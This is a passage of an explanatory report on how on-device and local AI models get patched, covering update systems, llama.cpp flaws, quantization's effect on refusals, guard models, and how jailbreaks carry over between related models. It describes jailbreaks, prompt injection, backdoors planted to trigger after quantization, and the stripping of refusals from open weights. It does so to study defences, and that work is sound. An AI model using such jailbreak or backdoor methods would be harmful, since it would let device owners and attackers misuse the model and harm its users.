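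Putting 9% and 35% into the formula gives a half-life of about 15.5 days. On that curve, about 106 million of a billion devices would remain unpatched after 90 days. This assumes the curve has the right shape, because two measurements are enough to set its two inputs but not to test its shape.

Verizon's own results look much worse, with organisations fully fixing only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, in a median time of 43 days, according to CyberScoop. The two results probably differ mainly because they count different things. If a company patches 99 of its 100 affected computers, it has closed 99% of the cases in Qualys's data but has not fully fixed the flaw. The previous year's Verizon study found that organisations had fully fixed about 54% of the flaws in firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network, in a median of 32 days, according to SecurityWeek.

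These measurements all come from organisations, which often have staff responsible for patching, and cover flaws known to be dangerous. Patching rates could be higher for consumer devices that update automatically, and much lower for those that don't. About 43% of Android devices run versions that Google no longer patches. Setting *a* to 0.43 for a flaw in Android's kernel would leave about 430 million of every billion devices exposed after a year. This estimate is probably too high, because some manufacturers still support older versions.

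The formula also leaves out the time before the fix reaches the device maker's update system. Shehada and Qian found a median delay of 181 days for Pixel phones. With that delay, all one billion devices in the first example would remain exposed for about six months after Linux developers published the fix, and the number would not fall to 212 million until day 271.

### How vendors update the models themselves

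Google, Microsoft and Apple can all send new versions of their on-device models to people's devices, which is the strongest counterexample to the claim that nobody can patch such models.

Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts. According to Google, it downloads the new model in the background while still using the old one, then switches without interrupting the user. Google can also correct a specialised function, such as proofreading, by sending a small set of additional weights, which Chrome checks for daily. Google's Thomas Steiner said on a company developer forum that users won't know when Chrome has updated the model (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). Users therefore don't have to do anything, which removes one of the most common reasons for missing a fix.

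Chrome downloads the whole main model again for every update, because the weights can change so much between versions that sending only the differences would be slow. At about 4 GB per copy, updating 100 million computers would transfer about 400 million GB. Updates also have to meet most of the conditions for the original download, including the connection requirement, so a laptop that always uses a phone's limited data plan may keep its old model. Someone who leaves Chrome open for weeks may also wait longer, because Chrome checks for a new main model at startup.

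Google says its model updates are regular, but the copy Chrome had just installed on Hanff's Mac was apparently more than eight months old. Google may not have released a newer version for that type of computer. It might still act quickly in an emergency, but a fast download system doesn't guarantee frequent fixes.

Microsoft sends new versions of Phi Silica, a small language model built into Windows on some newer PCs, through Windows Update. According to Microsoft's *KB5090934*, the notice for a version that runs on Intel processors, the update installs automatically but requires the latest cumulative update for Windows 11. A computer that has fallen behind on Windows updates will therefore miss the new model. Microsoft's *AI components release information* lists several Phi Silica updates on a single day in June 2025, but not how many computers installed them.

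Owners have less control over Phi Silica than over Chrome's model. According to Notebookcheck, users can remove only one of nine AI components that Microsoft delivers to these PCs, the one that creates images. Someone who learns of a flaw in Phi Silica can't simply delete the model while waiting for Microsoft to fix it.

Apple delivers major changes to its on-device model through operating system updates. According to its developer documentation, the model changes when a person updates to iOS 27 or the matching version for Apple's other devices. People who put off that update keep the older model. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to make sure that their apps work with all model versions, so Apple expects old ones to remain in use.

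These systems should get a corrected model to most supported devices that people use regularly. They don't cover open-weight models that owners have installed themselves, and an app maker that includes its own model has to update it.

### Why devices need a way to replace their signing algorithm

Automatic update systems depend on signatures. The vendor signs each update with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone finds a weakness that lets them forge signatures, the device cannot distinguish the vendor's updates from an attacker's. An attacker who can also get a file to the device could then install malicious firmware or a tampered model through the normal update process.

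A vendor has to replace the algorithm its devices use to check update signatures before attackers can forge those signatures. It first sends an update, signed with the old algorithm, that enables devices to check signatures made with the new one. It then signs later updates with the new algorithm and configures devices to reject the old signatures. A device left unused in a drawer during this period may miss the change. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, that device has no safe way to receive the new algorithm over the internet.

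Some devices can't switch to newer signature algorithms at all. Their chips may run the first signature check from permanent memory, which no update can alter. Cheap devices may also lack the space for the newer algorithms. The smallest signatures in ML-DSA, a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common older type.

This problem became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement named no algorithms, so device makers can't tell from it whether their update signatures are affected. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum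 standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Three days earlier, Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies, including Amazon and OpenAI, had backed a faster move to the new standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Devices may later have to move again. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. No systems in use depended on HAWK, but the result is a reason to build devices that can change algorithms more than once.

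Even a smaller change, such as replacing old security certificates, can be hard to deliver to every device. Windows PCs use Secure Boot to check the signatures of programs that run before Windows starts, and it relied on certificates from 2011 that began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), most PCs that receive automatic updates would get new certificates without their owners doing anything, but a fraction might first need new firmware from the manufacturer. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the new certificates can't receive new protections for its startup process, including fixes for ways to bypass BitLocker, which encrypts the computer's disk.

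## Why fixing a model is harder than fixing a program

Google, Microsoft and Apple can send a new model to most supported devices, but they first need a corrected one. How hard a flaw is to fix depends on whether it is in the model's weights or in the program that loads them and does the calculations. Developers can repair the program like any other software, but they have no equally dependable way to repair the weights.

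### Flaws in the program that runs the model

Ollama, LM Studio and many other programs for running open-weight models rely on the same free software, llama.cpp. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp that they presented in August at the hacker conference DEF CON. The vulnerabilities include familiar programming mistakes, such as using memory after another part of the program has released it.

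Two of the flaws, each with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, affect llama.cpp's server program when its owner has turned on a setting that unloads an idle model. One of them lets attackers run their own code on the machine without logging in, according to *CVE-2026-43631* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Tokarev and Itach got only partway to running their own code on the server, but they succeeded inside an Android app that used llama.cpp's old sample code.

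A programmer can find the lines responsible for such a flaw, change them and check that the mistake is gone, usually without affecting the rest of the program. The oss-security *Security Advisory* (2026) proposes changes for six other flaws in how llama.cpp reads model files, some as small as rejecting a number above a set limit. Version numbers also show who still needs a fix. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-34159* describes a critical llama.cpp flaw that developers fixed in version b8492, so anyone with an older version should update.

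Even an easy fix can take a long time. Tokarev and Itach made their first report in July 2025, and llama.cpp's maintainers closed several of their reports without fixing anything. Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched on 1 June 2026, when the researchers published their own patches for them. The maintainers replaced the Android sample code in December 2025, but dozens of other projects had copied the old version, and each has to replace its own copy.

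### Flaws in the weights

The weights can have several kinds of flaw. A jailbreak works because the model's training to refuse doesn't cover every way of asking. Prompt injection works because the model receives its user's instructions and other text, such as a web page, as one sequence of tokens, and doesn't reliably obey only the user's instructions. A model may also have a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone has trained it to show only when a particular trigger appears. It may also have memorised private data that it can repeat to strangers.

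Signed updates don't prevent backdoors. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that an officially released model can still contain one. Testing the model before quantization may not reveal the problem. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization.

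Memorisation is easier to test for. AVID, a public database of AI flaws, records a test of whether Moonshot's Kimi K2 model had memorised passages of literature. The model passed only 76 of 256 checks. A model can memorise personal information in the same way.

Research on defences has neglected some of these problems. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 on AI models that run on devices, including models that don't handle language. About a third of the papers on attacks dealt with inputs designed to make a model go wrong, but none of the papers on defences did.

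### What it takes to repair the weights

Suppose a phone maker learns that certain prompts get its model to help with fraud. Its developers can reproduce the problem, but they can't trace it to a faulty line of code, because the behaviour comes from calculations involving billions of weights.

Tools for looking inside a model help only a little. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested four such methods on 17 versions of language models, some of which refused far fewer harmful requests after quantization. None reliably identified the dangerous versions. The neurons most associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was also true in versions that still refused. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on testing the model's behaviour.

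To change that behaviour, they can train the model further on examples of the right response, which may alter every weight. They can also train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the originals alone. In a common design, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a large matrix of original weights, *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The adapter is therefore much quicker to download than a new model, but it works properly only with the version of the model it was trained for. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also warns that adapters are easy to steal or tamper with, and that someone who has one can more easily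 work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

The developers then have to check what else has changed. A model that refuses more requests for help with fraud might also refuse to explain how to recognise a scam. Kaya found this kind of side effect in a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. The 4-bit version complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. A repair can also weaken unrelated abilities, so the developers need to repeat their tests of tasks such as translation and summarising.

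If the vendor has changed the original weights, it must quantize the model again for each type of chip and each program that will run it. This conversion can go wrong. One 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B was so damaged that Kaya left it out of the analysis. The number of versions to test also grows quickly. Kadadekar's study of six models had 51 combinations of model and format. After testing, the vendor still has to send each device a file that may be several gigabytes.

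### How well small and quantized models refuse

Small models generally start with weaker defences. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) tested small and large language models against several kinds of jailbreak and found the small ones more vulnerable. Quantization can then change how often a model refuses, even if it remains good at other tasks. Li and colleagues call such a change security drift:

Δ*S* = |*S*(original) − *S*(compressed)|

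Here *S* is any measure of security, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. The formula gives the size of the change but not its direction, and studies have found both increases and decreases in *S*.

*MOMAT* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, each before and after quantization. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two smaller Qwen models and used another AI model to judge the answers. The table compares their results with those of Kaya and Kadadekar for 4-bit versions of various models. The AWQ and GPTQ methods use sample text to decide how to round the weights, and Q4_K_M is a common format for llama.cpp.

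| Study | Model | Measure | Change after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MOMAT* | 7 billion parameters | Successful attacks, two tests | Up 4.4 and 3.0 points |
| *MOMAT* | 13 billion parameters | Successful attacks, two tests | Down 0.7 and 2.0 points |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Compliance with 300 harmful requests | From 14.7% to 19.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Compliance with 450 harmful requests | From 56.7% to 77.6% |
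| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts | From 45.0% to 34.8% |
| Kaya | Qwen3-4B | Compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts | Up 3.8 points |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | Refusal of harmful requests | Down 68.2 points |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | Refusal of harmful requests | Down 22.7 points |
| Kadadekar | Six models, Q4_K_M | Refusal of harmful requests | At most 2.7 points either way |

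The largest drops in refusals are also the easiest to miss. In nine of Kadadekar's 51 combinations, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of the model's writing stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ.

Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B became less safe, while Kaya found that it complied with fewer jailbreaks. The difference may be because they used different 4-bit versions and different prompts. Kaya's main version used simple rounding, and Kaya's AWQ version did not show the same fall in compliance. In both studies, Q4_K_M had little effect on refusals, although Kadadekar advises against assuming that it is safe for every model.

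Kaya also investigated why the direction varies. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, produced versions that on average behaved almost like the original. Reversing the real rounding errors, so that each weight moved the opposite way, reversed the effect on refusals. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, and the number of bits alone can't predict it. Someone who converts a model at home can produce a pattern that nobody has tested.

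Some of the smaller changes in the table may be due to chance. The rise for Qwen3-4B in Agnihotri and colleagues' test was 13 more requests out of 300. Kaya's similar result for a version of the same model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even storing weights with 8 bits, which had no clear effect on the overall rates, changed the judged result for 3% to 10% of prompts in one of Kaya's tests.

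Compliance rates also depend on what counts as compliance. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B complied far more often after quantization, but 42% of its answers were too repetitive to make sense, up from 3%, so many of them would have been useless to a criminal. AI judges can also undercount compliance by missing harmful answers. In one test of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's AI judge found harmful content in about 21% of replies, compared with about 38% according to Kaya's own labels. Much of the disagreement was over replies that the test had cut off just as they began to comply.

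These studies cover only a few models, mostly in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls earlier findings mixed and says researchers have largely neglected other languages. Developers also shrink models by pruning, which removes weights that seem to contribute little. Huang and colleagues argue that refusals may depend on a small number of specialised weights, which pruning can remove because they contribute little to ordinary text.

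### Repairing a model during or after quantization

Some repairs can be quick and need little hardware. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* proposes protecting the most important weights during quantization. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts quantization to restore refusals that a model has lost through fine-tuning. It did this for a 7-billion-parameter model in less than 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Without such a method, developers who find a safety problem after release often have to repeat the fine-tuning.

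*Q-resafe* (2025) proposes safety patches for models after quantization. Its tests cover models quantized with ordinary data and with deliberately harmful examples.

Developers can also use a quick check to decide which versions to test first. Kadadekar built one based on how the wording of a model's refusals changes after quantization. It flagged all ten versions with the most worrying results, including one borderline case, and rated 23 of 45 versions as low risk. But Kadadekar set the threshold using the same 45 versions, so the check may work less well on others.

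These methods reduce the computing needed to produce a corrected file. The forty minutes of computing doesn't include testing that file, making versions for other devices or getting them to users. A vendor with one model and a few supported phones could do all this fairly easily. But the developer of an open-weight model can't repair every version that other people have made, because some of those versions exist only on their owners' computers.

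### Filters and guard models

A vendor can also leave the weights alone and change the filters or guard models around them. A filter might be a short list of rules for blocking certain requests, while a guard model is a separate AI model that checks requests or answers. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system for small language models that combines both. Operators can change its rules and settings without retraining the language model. A new rule may be only a few kilobytes, so even a device with a slow connection can download it.

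A guard model with 1 billion parameters takes up 0.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Running it beside a 2 GB language model increases the memory needed for weights by a quarter, and reading every request and answer takes time and battery power. *GUARD-SLM* avoids much of this overhead by checking the language model's own intermediate calculations. It substantially reduced successful jailbreaks in tests on three small models with nine kinds of attack. Because it relies on the language model's calculations, it would probably need adjusting whenever the vendor changed that model.

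Filters also have to work together. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran the final check without the reference material that an earlier step had found, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A vendor that changes one filter should therefore retest the whole system. A guard model can also have the same kinds of flaw in its weights as the model it protects.

Filters mainly help owners who choose to keep them, for example when an owner's assistant reads a malicious email. The vendor can improve filters quickly after a new attack appears.

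### Why owners can refuse or undo a repair

Owners of open-weight models can choose not to install a corrected model file or a repair that comes as an adapter. If they do install a model retrained to refuse more requests, they can remove the new refusals by the same method that removes the old ones. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in *CTC Sentinel*, a counterterrorism journal published at the US military academy West Point, discusses terrorist misuse of "abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed.

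A vendor has more control over a locked device. Oesch and colleagues describe protections that restrict a device to approved models and prevent it from returning to an older version. These protections don't apply to a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer.

For open-weight models, developers therefore have the most influence before they publish the weights. They can remove private information from the training data, look for backdoors and test the quantized versions that people are likely to use. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Because owners can remove safeguards, a developer may also want to limit what the model can do.

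### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. British and American government testers had found that its predecessor, Kimi K3, helped with hacking without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The new model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. The company removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

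Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel, and a model passed a task if it produced a working attack within three attempts. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

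The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the new model would have improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts prevented only 9.5 points of that improvement, about a sixth. Writing an attack probably depends heavily on the general programming skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. A company willing to give up more of those skills might achieve a larger reduction.

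Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing the most dangerous capabilities available to the public. It says that open models help defenders check old code for flaws, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison leaves out the control that a closed model's provider keeps after release.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights would take up about 1,500 GB, which is too much for a phone or an ordinary laptop, but developers of smaller models can also remove material before training. An owner who wants the missing skill then has to teach it to the model, which is probably harder than removing a refusal that was added after training. Someone with suitable training data and enough computing power could still do it.

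## When many devices share the same flaw

A jailbreak or backdoor that works on one copy of a model generally works on every identical copy, so the damage it can do depends on how many devices run that model. Spreading devices across many models makes a very large failure less likely, but it doesn't reduce the average number of devices that fail.

### A worked case with one billion devices

Suppose one billion devices run *K* different models, each on the same number of devices, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. The expected number of affected devices is:

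*K* × 0.01 × (1 billion ÷ *K*) = 10 million

The *K*s cancel, so the average is always 10 million. With one model, there is a 99% chance that no device fails and a 1% chance that they all do. With 100 models, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. When that happens, usually only one model is flawed, and 10 million devices fail.

| Models (*K*) | Devices per model | Chance of at least one flawed model | Chance that 100 million or more devices fail | Average number of models to fix |
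|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 million | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 million | 63% | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | Over 99.99% | Practically zero | 10 |

Whether diversity helps depends on how the harm grows with the number of devices. If a failure of a billion devices is exactly 100 times as bad as a failure of 10 million, the average harm is the same for any number of models. But a very large failure could overwhelm the people and services needed to repair it, which would make harm grow faster than the number of devices. If harm grew with the square of that number, the average harm would be about 50 times greater with one model than with 100.

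Diversity can also help an attacker. Someone who needs only a few hundred thousand devices, say to flood a website with traffic, could get them through a flaw in any one of the 100 models. The chance of finding such a flaw is 63% with 100 models and 1% with one.

More models also need more fixes. If each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw each year, a single model needs a fix about once a century, while 100 models need about one a year. Each fix goes to fewer devices, but developers still have to write and test it. Small vendors may also be worse at delivering fixes. Suppose there are 1 billion devices in total. If one large vendor supplied them all and its fixes never reached 10% of them, an average of 1 million devices would be left permanently exposed each year. If 100 small vendors supplied them and their fixes never reached 40%, the average would be 4 million.

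### Why 100 models can behave like two

The calculation assumes that the models fail independently, which is unlikely if their developers all started from the same open-weight model. Suppose each of 100 products still has a 1% chance of a flaw, but half of that risk comes from a shared base model. The base then has a 0.5% chance of a flaw that all 100 products inherit, and each product has about a 0.5% chance of a flaw of its own. On average, 10 million devices are still affected. However, the chance that all one billion fail is now 0.5%, half of what it would be with a single model. With independent models it would be 0.01^100, which is effectively zero.

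Diversity is also lower than it looks when a few models are much more popular than the rest. A common measure is the effective number of variants:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σ(share²)

Each share is the fraction of devices that run one variant. With 100 equally common variants, the formula gives 100. If one variant runs on half the devices and 99 others split the rest evenly, it gives about 4. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is.

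This formula also assumes independence. To allow for a correlation *ρ* between the failures of any two models, it becomes:

effective number = 1 ÷ (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × Σ(share²))

The correlation is 0 if the models' failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. In the shared-base example it is about 0.5, which gives an effective number of about 2, so the number of failing devices would vary about as much with these 100 products as with two unrelated models.

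### The debate about Windows

Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security experts made a similar argument about Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They considered this a monoculture, a population in which most devices run the same software and so share its flaws, and saw avoiding it as the only solution.

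Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @Stake after the paper came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Microsoft was a major @Stake customer. But at a debate during the 2004 Usenix conference, about two thirds of the few hundred system administrators and engineers present seemed to side with Geer in favouring more diversity, IT World Canada (2004) reported.

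Others thought that diversity was the wrong response. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reported one analyst's view that companies should not conclude from the paper that they needed a wider mix of software. Schneier came to share some of these doubts. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still considered monocultures dangerous but found three problems with the original argument:

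- Computers with the same operating system differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, settings and antivirus software. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion that it could have reached.
- Diversity is expensive. One system that experts have secured can be safer than two that their administrators understand less well.
- Two or three alternatives provide little diversity, and an attacker may be able to enter a company's network through the weakest of them.

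The first of these points applies better to some on-device models than to others. An open-weight model may run in hundreds of apps with different filters and instructions, so a jailbreak that works in one app may fail in another. A phone maker's built-in assistant is likely to have the same weights, filters and instructions on every phone of a given model, which would make those phones more alike than Windows computers were.

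Microsoft found a way to add some diversity without asking customers to use different products. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would randomize the location of code in memory, so that an attack relying on a fixed location would not work on every computer. Geer told eWeek that Microsoft's change of direction felt like "total vindication".

Geer later worried more about shared components than about Windows. Slashdot quotes a post Geer wrote after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. For local models, llama.cpp is a shared component comparable to OpenSSL.

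Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging decision-making algorithms by a quick analogy with crop failures. They doubt that using one algorithm throughout hiring or lending would increase the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere. That is a different problem from one attack working on many devices.

### Do attacks work on related models?

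For language models, how much diversity helps depends on how often an attack on one model also works on others. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open-weight chat models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five different tasks, then built jailbreaks without access to the fine-tuned version they were attacking. Their method worked for 63% to 89% of harmful requests, depending on the original model. An older method worked for only 9% to 40%, so how much carries over depends partly on the attacker's skill.

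Quantization gave little protection against these jailbreaks. For models fine-tuned on one of the tasks, the average success rate was 75% at 16 bits and 73.5% at 4 bits. Someone who finds a jailbreak on a full-size public model can therefore expect it to work on many compressed copies too.

Attacks that change the weights survive quantization less well. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) found that jailbreaks created by altering a 16-bit model often still worked after conversion to 8 bits, but much less often after conversion to 4. Coarser rounding may erase some of the changes.

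Some attacks might work only on the quantized copy. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for text that would make a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply while the original refused. On 426 requests not used in the search, the text widened the gap between the two versions' compliance rates from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Most of that increase came from the original refusing more often, while the 4-bit version's compliance rate rose by only about 2 points.

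### Do separately trained models fail differently?

Developers could try to make models fail differently by training each one from scratch. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, produced by three separate training runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model.

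The table compares pairs of these models. The last column covers prompts that got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten, and shows how often they also got past the other model's refusals.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation between the prompts' success rates | Prompts that also worked on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data but separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
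| Neither the same data nor the same run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new training run changed the models' weaknesses more than new data did, but the models still shared many of them. The prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another trained separately on the same data. An attacker who tries several strong prompts would therefore probably still succeed.

These correlations describe which prompts work, so they can't be used as *ρ* in the formula for the effective number of variants. The models were also all small and had similar safety training. If two phone makers adapted the same base model in different ways, their models would probably be less similar than the pairs in the first row.

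Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, can make models from different companies more alike. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different attacks it would take to break every model in a group. For eight models from five providers, the average was 5.4 attacks. Training all eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 reduced this to 4.1, and further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced it to 3.8. In a group of six, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. The search may have missed more efficient attacks, so the true numbers could be lower.

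Distillation can have this effect even when the outputs used are harmless. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained one model on another's answers to harmless prompts alone, and found that jailbreaks developed on the trained model then worked better on the model that had supplied the answers. They also found that attacks carried over more readily between models that represented text in similar ways internally.

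Using several providers may not prevent shared mistakes either. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies made more correlated errors than two less capable models from the same company. If that also holds outside finance, small on-device models may make more varied errors than frontier models, although each may make more errors.

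Tan and colleagues also tested a defence that resembles Microsoft's code scrambling. Before fine-tuning a public model, a company secretly rearranges and rescales the model's weights without changing its answers. For four models, this cut the jailbreaks' success rates from 67–89% to 18–31%. It isn't obvious why the defence works so well, since the rearranged model should respond to every jailbreak exactly as the original does until fine-tuning begins. The defence also depends on keeping the rearranged model secret, which is difficult when attackers can extract it from a phone.

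### Scanning the internet for Ollama

The best-known evidence of a monoculture among local models comes from *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report by SentinelLABS, a security company's research group. SentinelLABS worked with the internet-scanning firm Censys to find computers running Ollama that anyone online could reach. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet.

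Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (computers reachable online) in 130 countries. They saw 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

The total of 175,108 is therefore much larger than the number of hosts exposed at any one time. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, "Open Ollama servers often bear traces of strangers"). An earlier count in Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 10,600, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. Home internet addresses can change, so the longer scan may have counted some computers more than once.

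Despite being spread across many networks, the hosts ran similar models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common families, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or days online. The hosts also had several technical features in common:

| Feature | Share of hosts |
|---|---|
| A model in the Q4_K_M format | 48% |
| A model that advertises tool use | More than 48% |
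| A model designed for multi-step reasoning | 26% |
| A model with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 26% |
| A model that can interpret images | 22% |

If each host used only one format, a 48% share for Q4_K_M would limit the effective number of formats to about 4.3, no matter which formats the other hosts used. Many hosts hold several models, so this is only a rough estimate.

SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk, because a model with tools can run code or contact other systems as well as write text. However, a model listed as supporting tools may not have any connected to it. In Ollama's usual design, the model outputs a request for a tool, and a separate program controls whether the tool runs. The 48% figure therefore measures how many hosts have a model capable of tool use, but not how many would carry out a stranger's commands.

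Strangers have tried to use these machines. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of its 7,675 servers (54.8%), mostly in the names of models that the owners probably hadn't installed. Some entries from June were still there in November, which suggests nobody was checking those servers regularly.

### The "governance inversion" argument

SentinelLABS uses the term "governance inversion" for a mismatch between who is responsible for these models and who developed them. Responsibility is spread across the owners of thousands of homes and small server rooms, but most of them depend on models from a few developers. Regulation is usually designed for the reverse, in which a few companies operate services built from many suppliers' components.

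When someone misuses a model on a provider's server, investigators know which company to contact. They may not be able to identify the owner of an Ollama host in somebody's home. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Even when investigators can identify the owner, there may be no company with the authority to disconnect the model.

The argument strengthens the case for acting before a developer releases a model, since one decision can affect thousands of later installations. Companies between the developer and the device owner also influence what gets installed. Ollama, for example, chooses which versions people get by default, and its past use of Q4_K_M as the default for many models probably helps explain why that format is so common.

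### What the scan couldn't find

The scan covered only Ollama installations that were open to the internet. It missed those that kept the default local-only setting, as well as other programs and the models built into browsers and phones. Devices with built-in models could be more uniform, because a single vendor often chooses the model for all of them, but they may also be easier to update. The scan's percentages therefore can't be applied to on-device models in general.

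The shared format is also weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it seems. SentinelLABS warns that a vulnerability in how quantized models handle certain tokens could affect much of the ecosystem at once, but it doesn't identify such a vulnerability. A Llama model and a Qwen model stored as Q4_K_M still have different weights, so a jailbreak for one won't necessarily work on the other. Even two Llama models may come from separate training runs.

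*Mind the Gap* (2025) showed that preparing a model to turn harmful after quantization also works in the family of formats that includes Q4_K_M. This doesn't let attackers compromise clean copies that people already have.

A flaw in the software that runs the models is a clearer example of shared risk. Cornelißen explains that CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in versions of Ollama before 0.17.1, lets outsiders read some of what the program holds in memory. It could affect hosts whatever model or format they use, until their owners update Ollama. Rapid7 couldn't tell which versions the 7,675 servers in its scan were running, so the scan doesn't show how many still had the flaw.

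## What botnets have done with insecure devices

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices that an attacker controls. Criminals and governments have built botnets from millions of routers, cameras and TV boxes, usually by exploiting flaws or passwords that many of the devices shared. These cases show that attackers can take over neglected devices quickly and that it is hard to recover them.

### Mirai and default passwords

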